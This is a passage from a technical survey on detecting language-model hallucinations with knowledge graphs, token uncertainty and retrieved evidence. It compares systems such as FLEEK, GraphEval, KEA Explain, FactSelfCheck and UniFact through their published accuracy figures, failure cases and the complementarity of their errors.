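False claims about things that never existed are particularly hard to refute. ChatGPT generated the claim that the Greek politician Charilaos Florakis had a child named Artemis, although he had no children. The best match in LODsyndesis was a triple about his family name. Graphs mostly record what is true, so someone without children looks the same as someone whose children nobody has entered.

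### Dates, qualifiers and claims that don't fit a triple

A plain triple has no place for the time or circumstances of a fact. Wikidata therefore lets editors attach qualifiers to a statement, such as the year in which a person received an award. A check that ignores qualifiers can approve a false claim. Suppose a chemist won one prize in 1985 and another in 1990, and a model writes that she won the first in 1990. If the software splits this into "she won the first prize" and "she won a prize in 1990", it will find support for both parts.

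FLEEK keeps the parts together with what its developers call extended triples. "Taylor Swift moved to Nashville at the age of 14" becomes two entries with a shared identifier:

(Taylor Swift; moved; move_ID; place; Nashville)

(Taylor Swift; moved; move_ID; age; 14)

To check the place, the tool looks up which city she moved to at age 14, so that a later move doesn't count as evidence. It also matches the precision of the claim, so if the claim gives only a year of birth, the tool looks up the year rather than the full date.

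Other facts are true only for a time. "Taylor Swift is 30 years old", another of the tool's examples, was correct for one year. Populations, office holders and records change too, so the check must account for the date a claim refers to. If a text from 2019 names that year's prime minister, comparing the name with today's value may produce a false contradiction.

Many claims have no suitable triple. In *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose give the example of an answer that correctly says microwave ovens reheat food, then calls them the best kitchen appliance. The second claim is an opinion, which the software should set aside rather than report as a hallucination. Explanations, comparisons and advice cause similar problems. A graph might list the inventor and date of a medical test, but it is unlikely to have a relation for why doctors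 were slow to adopt it.

### Wrong and outdated entries

The graph may be wrong. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of error in automatically constructed graphs, including wrong mappings, outdated values and relations applied beyond their scope. An outdated value makes the check reject the new correct answer and support the old one. If a graph still listed Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, the check would support the same outdated answer from a model whose training data ended before the Paris Games.

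Wikidata has about 1.5 billion statements, too many for people to review one by one. Adam and Kliegr cite an estimate that 0.24% of statements, more than a million, share a subject and relation with other statements but lack a qualifier that Wikidata's rules require. These statements may be true, but if a graph lists two holders of an office without dates, a check can't determine which of them holds it now. Sources are often missing as well. For example, 53 statements about Václav Havel, the former Czech president, lacked a required reference, including statements about several of his awards.

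Language models can help check the graph, but not well enough to replace people. Adam and Kliegr had Llama 3 70B compare 3,438 biomedical statements, half of them false, with extracts from research papers. Of the statements it confirmed, 88% were true, but it confirmed only 44% of the true ones. The system by Ma and colleagues searches both the graph and the web before classifying a triple as true or false. Its average accuracy was 87.1% on test sets drawn from Freebase and 93.6% on those drawn from Wikidata. Ma and colleagues made the false triples by replacing one entity with another of the same type, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system detects outdated values, which were once correct.

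### How many claims can a graph decide?

The practical value of a graph check depends on how often it can return something other than "not found". The nearest figures come from the 2,000 ChatGPT facts:

| | DBpedia alone | LODsyndesis (400 graphs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct facts that the graph confirmed | 1,156 of 1,461 (79%) | 1,246 of 1,461 (85%) |
| Wrong facts for which the graph had the right answer | 299 of 539 (55%) | 313 of 539 (58%) |
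| All facts that the graph could decide | 1,455 of 2,000 (73%) | 1,559 of 2,000 (78%) |

Adding hundreds of graphs raised the total by only five percentage points. It also introduced conflicts over a few facts, such as the population of a place, and the researchers counted those facts as undecided.

This is close to a best case, because the subjects were famous, the prompt asked for facts in the form of DBpedia triples, and people judged whether the returned triples settled each fact. Ordinary answers contain obscure subjects and claims that don't fit the graph's relations, and software has to judge them. Coverage was also worse for wrong facts, which a hallucination detector needs to catch, than for correct ones. Even with all 400 graphs, the check would have left 42% of the errors undecided.

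A newer study, *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), covers a much wider range of subjects but uses text as evidence, not a graph. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, its text supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. But Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects. If claims about the other subjects count as undecided, the check would decide roughly 39% of all claims (0.567 × 0.696).

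It's hard to say whether a graph would do better than Wikipedia. Wikidata has over 100 million items, many more than Wikipedia has articles in any one language, but an article usually contains details that nobody has turned into triples. Ordinary chatbot output also includes advice and opinions, which can't be checked against either source. A reasonable guess from the two studies is that a public graph can settle most simple claims about famous subjects, but well under half of the claims in wide-ranging text.

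Contradictions are also rare (1.2% refuted) and easy to misjudge. A language model assigned the verdicts, and a person reviewed 99 of them, 33 for each verdict. The reviewer counted 24 refuted claims where the model had found 33.

### Three systems with "knowledge graph" in the description

Some detectors that use knowledge graphs consult an outside graph, while others build one from a supplied text or from the model's own answers, which adds structure but no new facts. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, by Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, covers 50 studies from 2023 to 2025. Seven used knowledge graphs as their main technique. Only three of these consulted an outside graph, and the other four built their own.

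FLEEK turns each triple into a question and sends it to both a search engine and a system that answers from an outside knowledge graph. A claim is "strongly supported" if it agrees with a single value from the graph, "likely supported" if at least one piece of evidence backs it, and "questionable" otherwise. The last label covers both contradicted claims and claims for which FLEEK found no evidence. Dolci and colleagues therefore criticise FLEEK for not addressing the incompleteness of knowledge graphs.

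Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested FLEEK on 50 answers from GPT-3 and 50 Wikipedia sentences in which they had replaced a linked entity with another of the same type. They counted a decision as correct only if the tool found the right words, label and evidence. When the pipeline used GPT-3, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.82 on the answers and 0.84 on the altered sentences. When it used Vicuna, a smaller open model, F1 was 0.73 and 0.70.

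With GPT-3, every "strongly supported" verdict was correct on both sets, which fits the perfect record of exact matches in DBpedia. "Questionable" verdicts were less reliable. On GPT-3's answers, the tool found all the questionable claims, but a third of its "questionable" labels were wrong. On the altered sentences, precision for this label was 88% and recall was 69%. The tests were small, one person labelled the data, and the tests didn't measure how much the graph contributed beyond the web search.

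*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 2 to turn a summary into triples, then used an entailment model to compare each triple with the article that the summary was based on, without consulting an outside graph. If the model gives any triple a probability of inconsistency above 0.5, GraphEval flags the summary and can show the user which triple caused the problem. This detects intrinsic hallucinations, but a summary that repeats a mistake in the article will pass.

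Sansford and colleagues compared GraphEval with giving the entailment model the whole summary at once. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated outputs that a detector flags and the share of sound outputs that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. Across three entailment models and three sets of summaries, GraphEval improved balanced accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on average. The gain was about 7 points on the two sets whose summaries averaged 49 and 63 words, but only 0.5 points on the set that averaged 18 words. A short summary contains few facts to separate, and the researchers note that some of its meaning may be lost in the conversion to triples.

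The experiment didn't compare triples with atomic claims written as ordinary sentences, so it doesn't show that triples are better. Flagging a whole text because of one bad triple also raises the risk of false alarms. If the entailment model has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound triple, independently of the others, a summary with ten triples, all sound, has a 40% chance of being flagged.

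KEA Explain takes evidence from Wikidata and adds entity descriptions from Wikidata and Wikipedia. It builds one graph from the model's answer and another from this evidence, keeping only the evidence triple most similar to each claim. It then computes a single similarity score for the two graphs and flags the answer if the score falls below a threshold. A language model uses the triples that differ between the graphs to write an explanation for the user.

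The score comes from the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, a method that compares each node together with its surroundings. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, give an example with two small graphs. Both have Paris as France's capital, but one has the euro as the currency and the other the franc. Counting the relations as nodes, each graph has five labels. In the first round, four labels match. The software then combines each label with those of its neighbours, which leaves three matches, and repeats this, which leaves two. Dividing the total by the 15 possible matches gives the similarity:

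(4 + 3 + 2) / 15 = 0.6

The actual system runs more rounds, which would lower this to between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on how labels spread along the links. But the system used a threshold of 0.3 for its test on general knowledge, so a text with one right fact and one wrong fact, like the sentence about Papanikolaou, could pass. A score for the whole graph hides a single error, much as average token probability does.

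That test used the 238 passages that GPT-3 generated for the SelfCheckGPT experiments. KEA Explain had a precision of 0.734, a recall of 0.984 and an F1 of 0.841. Because 73% of the sentences contain errors, flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.844. The system's balanced accuracy was 0.523, barely better than guessing, and it passed only about one in twenty accurate sentences. Haskins and Adams also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same data.

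They attribute the false alarms to entity matching. Wikidata may have no entry for an obscure person, or the software may link the name to a more general or unrelated entry. Either way, the evidence doesn't resemble the claim, and the check treats the low similarity as a sign of hallucination. This is another case of the open-world problem, since a claim can be true even when the check finds no evidence for it.

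KEA Explain did much better when it checked news summaries against the original articles instead of Wikidata, with a balanced accuracy of 0.761 on one set and 0.711 on another. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the method can work when the evidence covers the claims, and that the main difficulty was finding the right evidence in Wikidata.

### Giving a language model the triples

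A language model can also make the comparison if it is given the claim and the relevant part of the graph. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026 FEVER workshop on fact-checking) tested this on 300 claims from FactKG, a dataset built from DBpedia. Two models judged each claim first from memory and then with all the triples one step away from the entities in the claim, 37 on average.

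| Accuracy | From memory | With triples from DBpedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67% | 84.33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67% | 84.00% |

Both gains were statistically significant. For GPT-4.1-mini, the triples corrected 49 wrong verdicts and made 21 correct ones wrong. The second prompt also included worked examples of reasoning from triples, so the triples themselves may not account for all of the improvement.

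These results come from a test that leaves out the hardest parts of a real check. The claims came from DBpedia, so the graph was certain to cover their subjects, and the dataset had already matched the names to entities. The only labels were "supported" and "refuted", so a missing triple counted as a refutation. For example, one claim was that the artist Keith Haring "had a predecessor". Answering from memory, GPT-4.1-mini took this to mean an artistic influence. DBpedia lists no formal predecessor for him, so the test counted the claim as false.

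Results improved the most on claims about whether something has a certain property at all, by 34 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for GPT-4.1-mini. In an open world, where a fact missing from the graph may still be true, the right verdict on many of these claims would be "not found".

The missing third label also skewed the errors toward rejecting true claims. With the triples, GPT-4.1-mini rejected 37 of the 123 true claims (69.92% accuracy) and accepted 11 of the 177 false ones (93.79% accuracy). So 18% of its 203 "refuted" verdicts were wrong, even though the graph covered every subject. Some true claims depended on information that the triples only implied, such as when someone attended college.

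On claims that require a chain of several triples, GPT-4o-mini gained 10 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini gained nothing. Triples one step away may omit the middle of the chain, or the model may fail to connect the ones it has. Every verdict with graph evidence cited specific triples, about six on average, which a user can inspect. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't check whether the cited triples justified the verdicts.

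A much smaller model did better after training on the task. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 92.68% on the full test set of 9,041 claims after training on about 86,000 examples. It could read only 512 tokens at a time, and about half of the inputs were longer. In a smaller experiment with 9,645 training examples, it scored 52.70% when the software cut off the excess. Using ten triples that GPT-4.1-mini helped select raised this to 78.85%.

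Selecting relevant triples clearly helped, but ten triples chosen at random already gave 73.48% accuracy. A random ten out of about 50 would usually omit the decisive triple, so the model was probably relying partly on patterns in how the claims were worded. Accuracy on this dataset therefore doesn't measure only how well the model checks claims against a graph.

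## Does writing the model's own answers as a graph help?

Several detectors turn the model's answer into triples, then compare these with the model's other answers or its own confidence, without using an outside source of facts. Papers on these detectors still use the term "knowledge graph", so readers can easily assume that the detectors draw on outside knowledge. KEA Explain, by Haskins and Adams, does so by comparing the answer's triples with Wikidata.

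### Counting the samples that contain a fact

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, use no outside source. They apply the sampling idea behind SelfCheckGPT to single facts:

1. A language model lists the entities and relations in the answer, then writes each sentence as triples.
2. It turns each sampled answer into triples too, using the same list of entities and relations so that the same fact should come out in the same words.
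3. The score of a triple is 1 minus the share of samples that contain it.

Suppose a model writes that Georgios Papanikolaou, known for the Pap test, was born on 13 May 1886, and five more samples (invented here) give these details:

| Triple from the answer | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Papanikolaou, known for, Pap test) | Pap test | Pap test | Pap smear | Pap test | Pap test | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |
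| (Papanikolaou, date of birth, 13 May 1886) | 1883 | 13 May 1886 | 1883 | 1881 | no date | 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 |

The wrong date gets the higher score. The software scores the whole sentence by taking either the highest triple score (0.8) or the mean (0.5).

"Pap smear" counts against the first triple because this version requires an exact match. In a second version, a language model judges whether each sample's triples support the fact. It could accept "Pap smear", which would lower the score to 0. A third version gives the judge the sample's original text, so only the answer has to be converted to triples.

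If all five samples had given 13 May 1886, the score would be 0 in every version. DBpedia, which lists the year as 1883, would still contradict the date.

### More detail, but no better at finding false sentences

Sawczyn and colleagues tested the method on the GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT experiments and on 460 answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to a wider range of questions. Each answer came with 20 samples, and Llama 3.1 70B did the extraction and judging. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Each sentence's score is the highest score among its triples. People labelled the sentences, while GPT-4o labelled the individual facts by comparing them with Wikipedia text.

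| Method | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, wider questions | Single facts, biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 21.7 | 65.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.6 | 46.9 | 86.2 |
| FactSelfCheck, exact match | 88.5 | 48.5 | 88.0 |
| FactSelfCheck, judging sample triples | 91.8 | 40.6 | 92.3 |
| FactSelfCheck, judging sample text | 92.5 | 42.8 | 93.4 |

The graph format brought no clear gain on sentences. Exact matching narrowly beat SelfCheckGPT on the wider questions, but it was worse at identifying the correct sentences there (80.2 against 88.4). When a language model was the judge, the samples' plain text worked better than their triples on all three tests, so turning the samples into graphs seems to lose a little information.

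FactSelfCheck did better than SelfCheckGPT on single facts, but the comparison favours FactSelfCheck because SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences. Each fact's SelfCheckGPT score was the average score of the sentences it appeared in.

Scores for single facts are still useful because they can show which part of a sentence is wrong. GPT-3 described Kenan Hasagić as a Bosnian professional footballer, born on 28 April 1988, who plays as a midfielder, but he is a goalkeeper born in 1980. SelfCheckGPT gave the whole sentence the maximum score of 1.0. FactSelfCheck gave 1.00 to the birth date, 0.55 to "midfielder", 0.20 to "professional footballer" and 0 to "Bosnian".

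A model can use this detail to revise its text. When GPT-4o tried to correct the biographies from memory, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. Giving it a list of suspicious sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspicious facts raised it to 31%. Most sentences were still wrong, because the list shows where the errors are but doesn't supply the correct facts.

FactSelfCheck often raises false alarms. At the threshold with the best F1 on this data, it missed only 175 of 3,705 false facts but flagged 832 of 1,783 true ones, or 47%. It also takes more computation than SelfCheckGPT. For a biography with eight sentences and 23 facts, judging every fact against 20 sample texts takes 470 calls to a language model, compared with 160 for SelfCheckGPT. Exact matching takes only 30 calls, so it saves computation where its lower accuracy is acceptable.

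### Having a model check its own triples

In *Lie to Me*, Kale and Alfeo (2025) tested whether triples also help when a model checks its own output without sampling. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two kinds of self-check. In self-questioning, the model writes a question about the statement, answers it and scores how well the two agree. In self-confidence, it gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The graph versions apply the same check to each triple and average the results.

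The first dataset was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model. The second was 501 sentences based on 50 Wikipedia introductions, in which a person had planted errors. On this second set, Kale and Alfeo also tested a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares embeddings across 20 samples. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

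| Check | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, triples | Gemini, plain | Gemini, triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA, self-questioning | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA, self-confidence | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Planted errors, self-questioning | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Planted errors, self-confidence | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Planted errors, SelfCheckGPT | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

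Triples helped in nine of the ten comparisons, and the average gain across all ten was 0.09. Accuracy rose by about 0.06, though Kale and Alfeo chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the test data.

The higher scores on the second dataset are weak evidence about a model's own confident errors, because someone else planted the errors in that dataset and the model may well know the right facts. On SimpleQA, where the models made the errors themselves, accuracy with triples was only 0.56 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

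SelfCheckGPT probably gains so much because the graph version compares texts of similar length. It compares each triple with the most similar triple in the sample, while the plain version compares the embedding of a sentence of about 14 words with that of a whole sample of about 169 words. Even with this gain, sampling did worse than self-confidence. Kale and Alfeo suggest that strong models give fairly stable answers, which leaves less disagreement to measure.

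Checking facts one at a time, like rewording a question, helps mainly when the model has the right fact but didn't use it in its answer.

### Is it the graph or the splitting?

Triples both split the text into single facts and put those facts into a fixed format. Neither GraphEval nor Kale and Alfeo tested atomic claims written as ordinary sentences, which would have separated the effects of these two changes.

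*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote biographies and texts about science and geography, with ten samples for each. The simplest method splits the text into atomic claims, kept as sentences, and uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly each sample supports each claim.

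*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) introduced a more complex method, which builds a network linking each claim to every answer that supports it. The paper shows that counting a claim's links is the same as measuring ordinary agreement between samples. Other measures use the shape of the whole network, such as how few steps separate a claim from the other claims and answers. These links differ from triples, which connect two entities.

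The best result of each type, averaged over the ten combinations of model and dataset, is an AUROC of 0.65 for whole sentences, 0.727 for atomic claims and 0.729 for atomic claims with the network. Splitting the text into claims therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. The sentence figure isn't strictly comparable, because a sentence with several claims is wrong more often than a single claim. With ten samples, the network method needed about 31 extra generations per answer, compared with 11 for the simple method. An automatic grader labelled the claims using Wikipedia text, which the detectors had no access to.

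Splitting an answer into claims also makes it possible to delete the doubtful ones, and this doesn't require triples either. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%.

### Spreading uncertainty along the links

A graph should be more useful when the detector needs the connections between facts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Modeling with Semantic Graph for Hallucination Detection*, use them to spread token uncertainty. Their graph comes from a parser that works out which entity does what to which other entity. It also connects sentences that mention the same entity. The method has four steps:

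1. An open Llama model reads the finished text and supplies token probabilities. A token's uncertainty is high when the leading candidates have low probabilities, and it rises with the token's position in the text.
2. The subject of a relation passes part of its uncertainty to the object. If the model is unsure of a person's name, the birthplace linked to it becomes more suspicious too.
3. The score of a sentence combines the uncertainty of its entities with that of all its tokens.
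4. For the whole passage, the software multiplies each sentence's uncertainty by the probability that a linked sentence contradicts it, then averages the results.

The last step is meant to catch conflicts such as a driver who was born in 1972 and raced until 1968. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the multiplication can only lower a sentence's score. An invented biography with no internal contradictions would therefore get a low score, however uncertain the model was.

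On the GPT-3 biographies, the new method's passage scores had a correlation of 0.776 with human judgements. The best earlier method based on token probabilities reached 0.772, and SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant had reached about the same level with 20 samples, so the new method's main advantage is that it needs no samples. It was much better at finding major errors in partly sound passages, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 61.7%, compared with 48.8% for the best method that Chen and colleagues tested against it.

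The paper's headline improvement of 19.78% comes from a different dataset, 200 Chinese summaries of users' notes from the social media company Xiaohongshu. The rank correlation rose from 0.413 to 0.611 on these summaries. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't easily check this result.

The graph itself seems to contribute less. Without the contradiction step, the correlation on the biographies fell only from 0.776 to 0.759. Removing the highest candidate probability from the token score cut the correlation to 0.233, so the method depends mostly on ordinary token probabilities. Chen and colleagues didn't test removing only step 2, so the effect of spreading uncertainty between entities is unclear.

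### What the triples leave out

Extraction can change a claim before any check begins. In the Hasagić biography, GPT-3 wrote that he started his career at Željezničar. FactSelfCheck's extractor turned this into a triple giving Željezničar as his current club, so the claim about the start of his career never received a score. Extraction produced nothing for 1% of the sentences in the biographies and 6% of those in the answers to wider questions, and the software gave these sentences a default score of 0.5.

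Even accurate triples can lose the connection between facts. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." The sentence yields two true triples, one for the prize and one for the theory, but it is false because he won for other work. Their detector lets neighbouring triples influence each other before it compares samples. They report better results than earlier methods, but Sawczyn and colleagues object that Fang's team tuned six settings on the test data.

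Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, keep more of the original meaning by attaching qualifiers such as dates to each triple. Their system, HRKG-HD, also makes every fact its own node, so shared entities can connect distant facts. They tested it on long encyclopedia-style articles about 300 entities, with five samples each. People had labelled the sentences using reference texts and online sources.

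The advantage appeared on errors that depended on distant facts, where F1 was 77.5%, compared with 67.2% for the method by Fang and colleagues. On errors that could be judged on their own, F1 was 62.0%, the same as for several simpler methods. Dropping the qualifiers lowered sentence-level F1 on the articles from 72.4% to 58.2%.

These results probably overstate the benefit for ordinary text, because the prompts for the articles asked for qualifiers and long chains of dependent facts. It is also hard to explain why replacing the network that passes information between facts with a simpler one cut F1 from 72.4% to 51.5%, since the original network was never trained.

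## Do the two kinds of detector make different mistakes?

The two kinds of detector mostly make different mistakes, at least when the outside evidence is retrieved text. In the largest direct comparison, uncertainty methods and evidence-based checks were wrong about the same answers only slightly more often than chance would predict. A literature search found no equivalent test with a knowledge graph, so the conclusion for graphs is based on reasoning and a few partial experiments.

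Combining detectors that make different mistakes is useful only if they are complementary. One has to be right often enough where the other is wrong, and there has to be a visible sign of which one to trust. Two detectors that guess by coin toss meet the first condition, because they disagree half the time and one of them is right whenever they do. They fail the second because there is no sign of which one is right.

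### What each detector should miss

For a false claim, the outcome should depend mainly on how sure the model is and whether the outside source covers the fact:

| False claim | The source covers the fact | The source doesn't cover the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is unsure | Both can catch it | Only the uncertainty estimate can catch it |
| The model is sure | Only the evidence-based check can catch it | **Both miss it** |

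DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. This error belongs at the top right if the graph has no entry for him. If the model had given 3 July every time, the error would belong at the bottom right. A wrong birth year for Georgios Papanikolaou, repeated in every sample, belongs at the bottom left because DBpedia has the correct year.

Low uncertainty and a "not found" verdict don't distinguish a confident error from an obscure fact that the model has learned correctly, because both can produce the same two results. Flagging every claim with these results would catch the confident errors among them but also flag the true claims.

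The pattern is similar for true claims. An uncertainty estimate may flag a true claim only because the model could word the answer in many ways. A source that covers the fact can correct this false alarm. If the source doesn't cover it, the false alarm remains, and a check that counts "not found" as false makes the same mistake.

The table assumes that the source is correct. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a graph by putting false facts into the graph before the system selected its evidence. For 43% of the affected questions in WebQSP, a set of questions based on web searches, the system gave a wrong answer that its graph-based checks didn't catch. A wrong entry can therefore leave an error undetected, as a missing one can, but the verdict is then "supported", which looks more trustworthy.

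No study has measured how many errors fall in the bottom-right cell. In one test, 400 knowledge graphs together lacked the right answer for 42% of ChatGPT's errors about famous Greek subjects. If coverage were the same for confident errors, a graph check would miss about two in five of them even with perfect matching.

### The UniFact comparison

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniFact, a test that runs both kinds of detector on the same answers. Older fact-checking datasets contain only finished claims, so they lack the token probabilities and repeated samples that uncertainty methods need. UniFact has a model answer questions during the test and records this data.

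The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, with 500 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. 2WikiMultihopQA supplied two separate question types, making six tests per model. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer and supporting passages. Four undergraduates then checked 1,602 labels, leaving out refusals to answer, and agreed with 97% of the "hallucination" labels and 99% of the others.

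The test compared 13 uncertainty methods, including some classifiers trained on hidden states, with four evidence-based checks. The checks had no access to the reference passages, so they searched 21 million short Wikipedia passages by keyword and used the top three. This makes it a test of retrieved text, not a knowledge graph. Two of the checks used Qwen2.5 32B to rate the answer against the passages, and two used a BERT classifier trained on labelled answers to other questions. One check of each type searched with the question alone, and the other searched with both the question and the model's answer.

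The table shows a selection of methods, with AUROCs over the 12 combinations of model and test:

| Method | Average | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Embedding similarity of samples | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Evidence check, BERT, question and answer | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
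| Evidence check, Qwen, question and answer | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Neither kind of detector was clearly better. The best uncertainty method beat the best evidence-based check in seven of the 12 cases, but the comparison included 13 uncertainty methods and only four evidence-based checks, which gave the uncertainty methods more chances to win.

Semantic entropy did badly, scoring below 0.5 in five cases, although Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.79. The samples contained a useful signal, because embedding similarity reached 0.75 on TriviaQA with Llama, where semantic entropy got 0.53. One possible reason for semantic entropy's low scores is that answers could run to 30 tokens, and full sentences with different details may rarely entail one another, as with the RAGTruth summaries. Whatever the reason, the low scores make UniFact a poor guide to how well semantic entropy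 complements an evidence-based check. Across all the uncertainty methods, 26 of 156 scores were below 0.5, compared with two of 48 for the evidence-based checks.

### Three measures of complementarity

Su and colleagues then took the detectors in pairs and counted which answers each one classified correctly. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, both detectors are right on 50, only A is right on 25, only B is right on 15, and both are wrong on 10. The three measures are:

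- **Disagreement** is the share of answers on which exactly one detector is right: (25 + 15) / 100 = 0.40.
- **Best possible gain** is the share on which at least one is right, minus the accuracy of the better detector: 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. This always equals the smaller of the two "only one is right" shares.
- **Error correction** is how often one detector is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions. A is right on 25 of B's 35 errors and B on 15 of A's 25, so the result is (0.71 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.66.

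The next table compares UniFact's averages with pairs of hypothetical detectors whose errors are independent:

| Pair | Disagreement | Best possible gain | Error correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniFact, one of each kind | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |
| UniFact, two uncertainty methods | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| UniFact, two evidence-based checks | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| Independent, both right 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
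| Independent, both right 70% of the time | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Independent, right 77% and 63% of the time | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Two coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Mixed pairs scored highest of the three UniFact groups on every measure, which is the main evidence that the two kinds of detector complement each other. But the hypothetical pairs show that these measures depend heavily on accuracy. Two detectors that guess at random are useless but have the largest possible gain in the table, while two excellent detectors rarely disagree because both are usually right.

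The best possible gain can't be achieved in practice because it assumes always picking the right detector when the two disagree. A real system has to rely on the detectors' scores. Averaging two of these scores worked better than using either alone on some UniFact tests, but not on others.

### Are the errors "orthogonal"?

Su and colleagues describe the two kinds of detector as "orthogonal", which, taken literally, would mean that one's failures are unrelated to the other's. The mixed pairs are less complementary than two independent detectors that are each right 70% of the time. They disagree about as often, but they correct 63% of each other's errors instead of 70%, and their best possible gain is 0.144 instead of 0.21.

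Much of the shortfall in gain comes from unequal accuracy. The average difference in accuracy within a pair, which equals the disagreement minus twice the best possible gain, is 14 percentage points for mixed pairs, 8 for two uncertainty methods and 18 for two evidence-based checks. Two independent detectors that are right 77% and 63% of the time, also 14 points apart, would have almost exactly the same disagreement and gain as the mixed pairs.

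A fairer test adjusts for accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) does this with a measure called error consistency, which its authors used to compare people with image-recognition models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the formulas. If two detectors are right with probabilities a and b, independent errors would make them agree on whether they are right in this share of cases:

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

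κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the detectors' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on the same cases. Two independent detectors that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes.

UniFact doesn't report κ, but the three averages allow a rough estimate if they are treated as describing one typical pair:

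| Typical pair | Accuracies | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of each kind | 74% and 60% | 12% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Two uncertainty methods | 73% and 65% | 15% | 9% | 0.27 |
| Two evidence-based checks | 73% and 55% | 17% | 12% | 0.20 |

On this estimate, the errors of mixed pairs are close to independent, so calling them "orthogonal" is roughly fair. The errors still overlap, since the two detectors in a pair were both wrong on about one answer in eight.

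*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that κ can't be high when two accuracies differ a lot. That limit doesn't explain the low κ here, because detectors that are right 74% and 60% of the time could reach 0.69.

A more serious concern is that many of the detectors were weak. A detector that guesses at random has a κ of about 0 with any other detector, so some of the near-independence is expected when many methods scored close to 0.5. A low κ between two detectors that both work well would be more convincing evidence that they make different mistakes.

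The comparison groups also make the mixed pairs look better. Four of the uncertainty methods are versions of SelfCheckGPT, and all four evidence-based checks use the same search engine and one of two verifiers. Methods with so much in common should make many of the same mistakes. Finally, turning a score into a right or wrong verdict requires a threshold, and Su and colleagues don't state how they chose theirs. Two detectors that ranked the answers identically would still disagree on many of them if one had a strict threshold and the other a lenient one.

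### How each kind fails

Su and colleagues give two examples of evidence-based checks failing. In the first, a model correctly said that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 Grinch film, but a search using only the question found nothing about her, and the check returned "hallucination". In the second, a model wrongly credited the theme from *S.W.A.T.*, which Barry De Vorzon wrote, to Michel Legrand and Al Burton. The search again found nothing relevant, but the check passed the answer. In both cases the check gave the right result once the search found the relevant passage.

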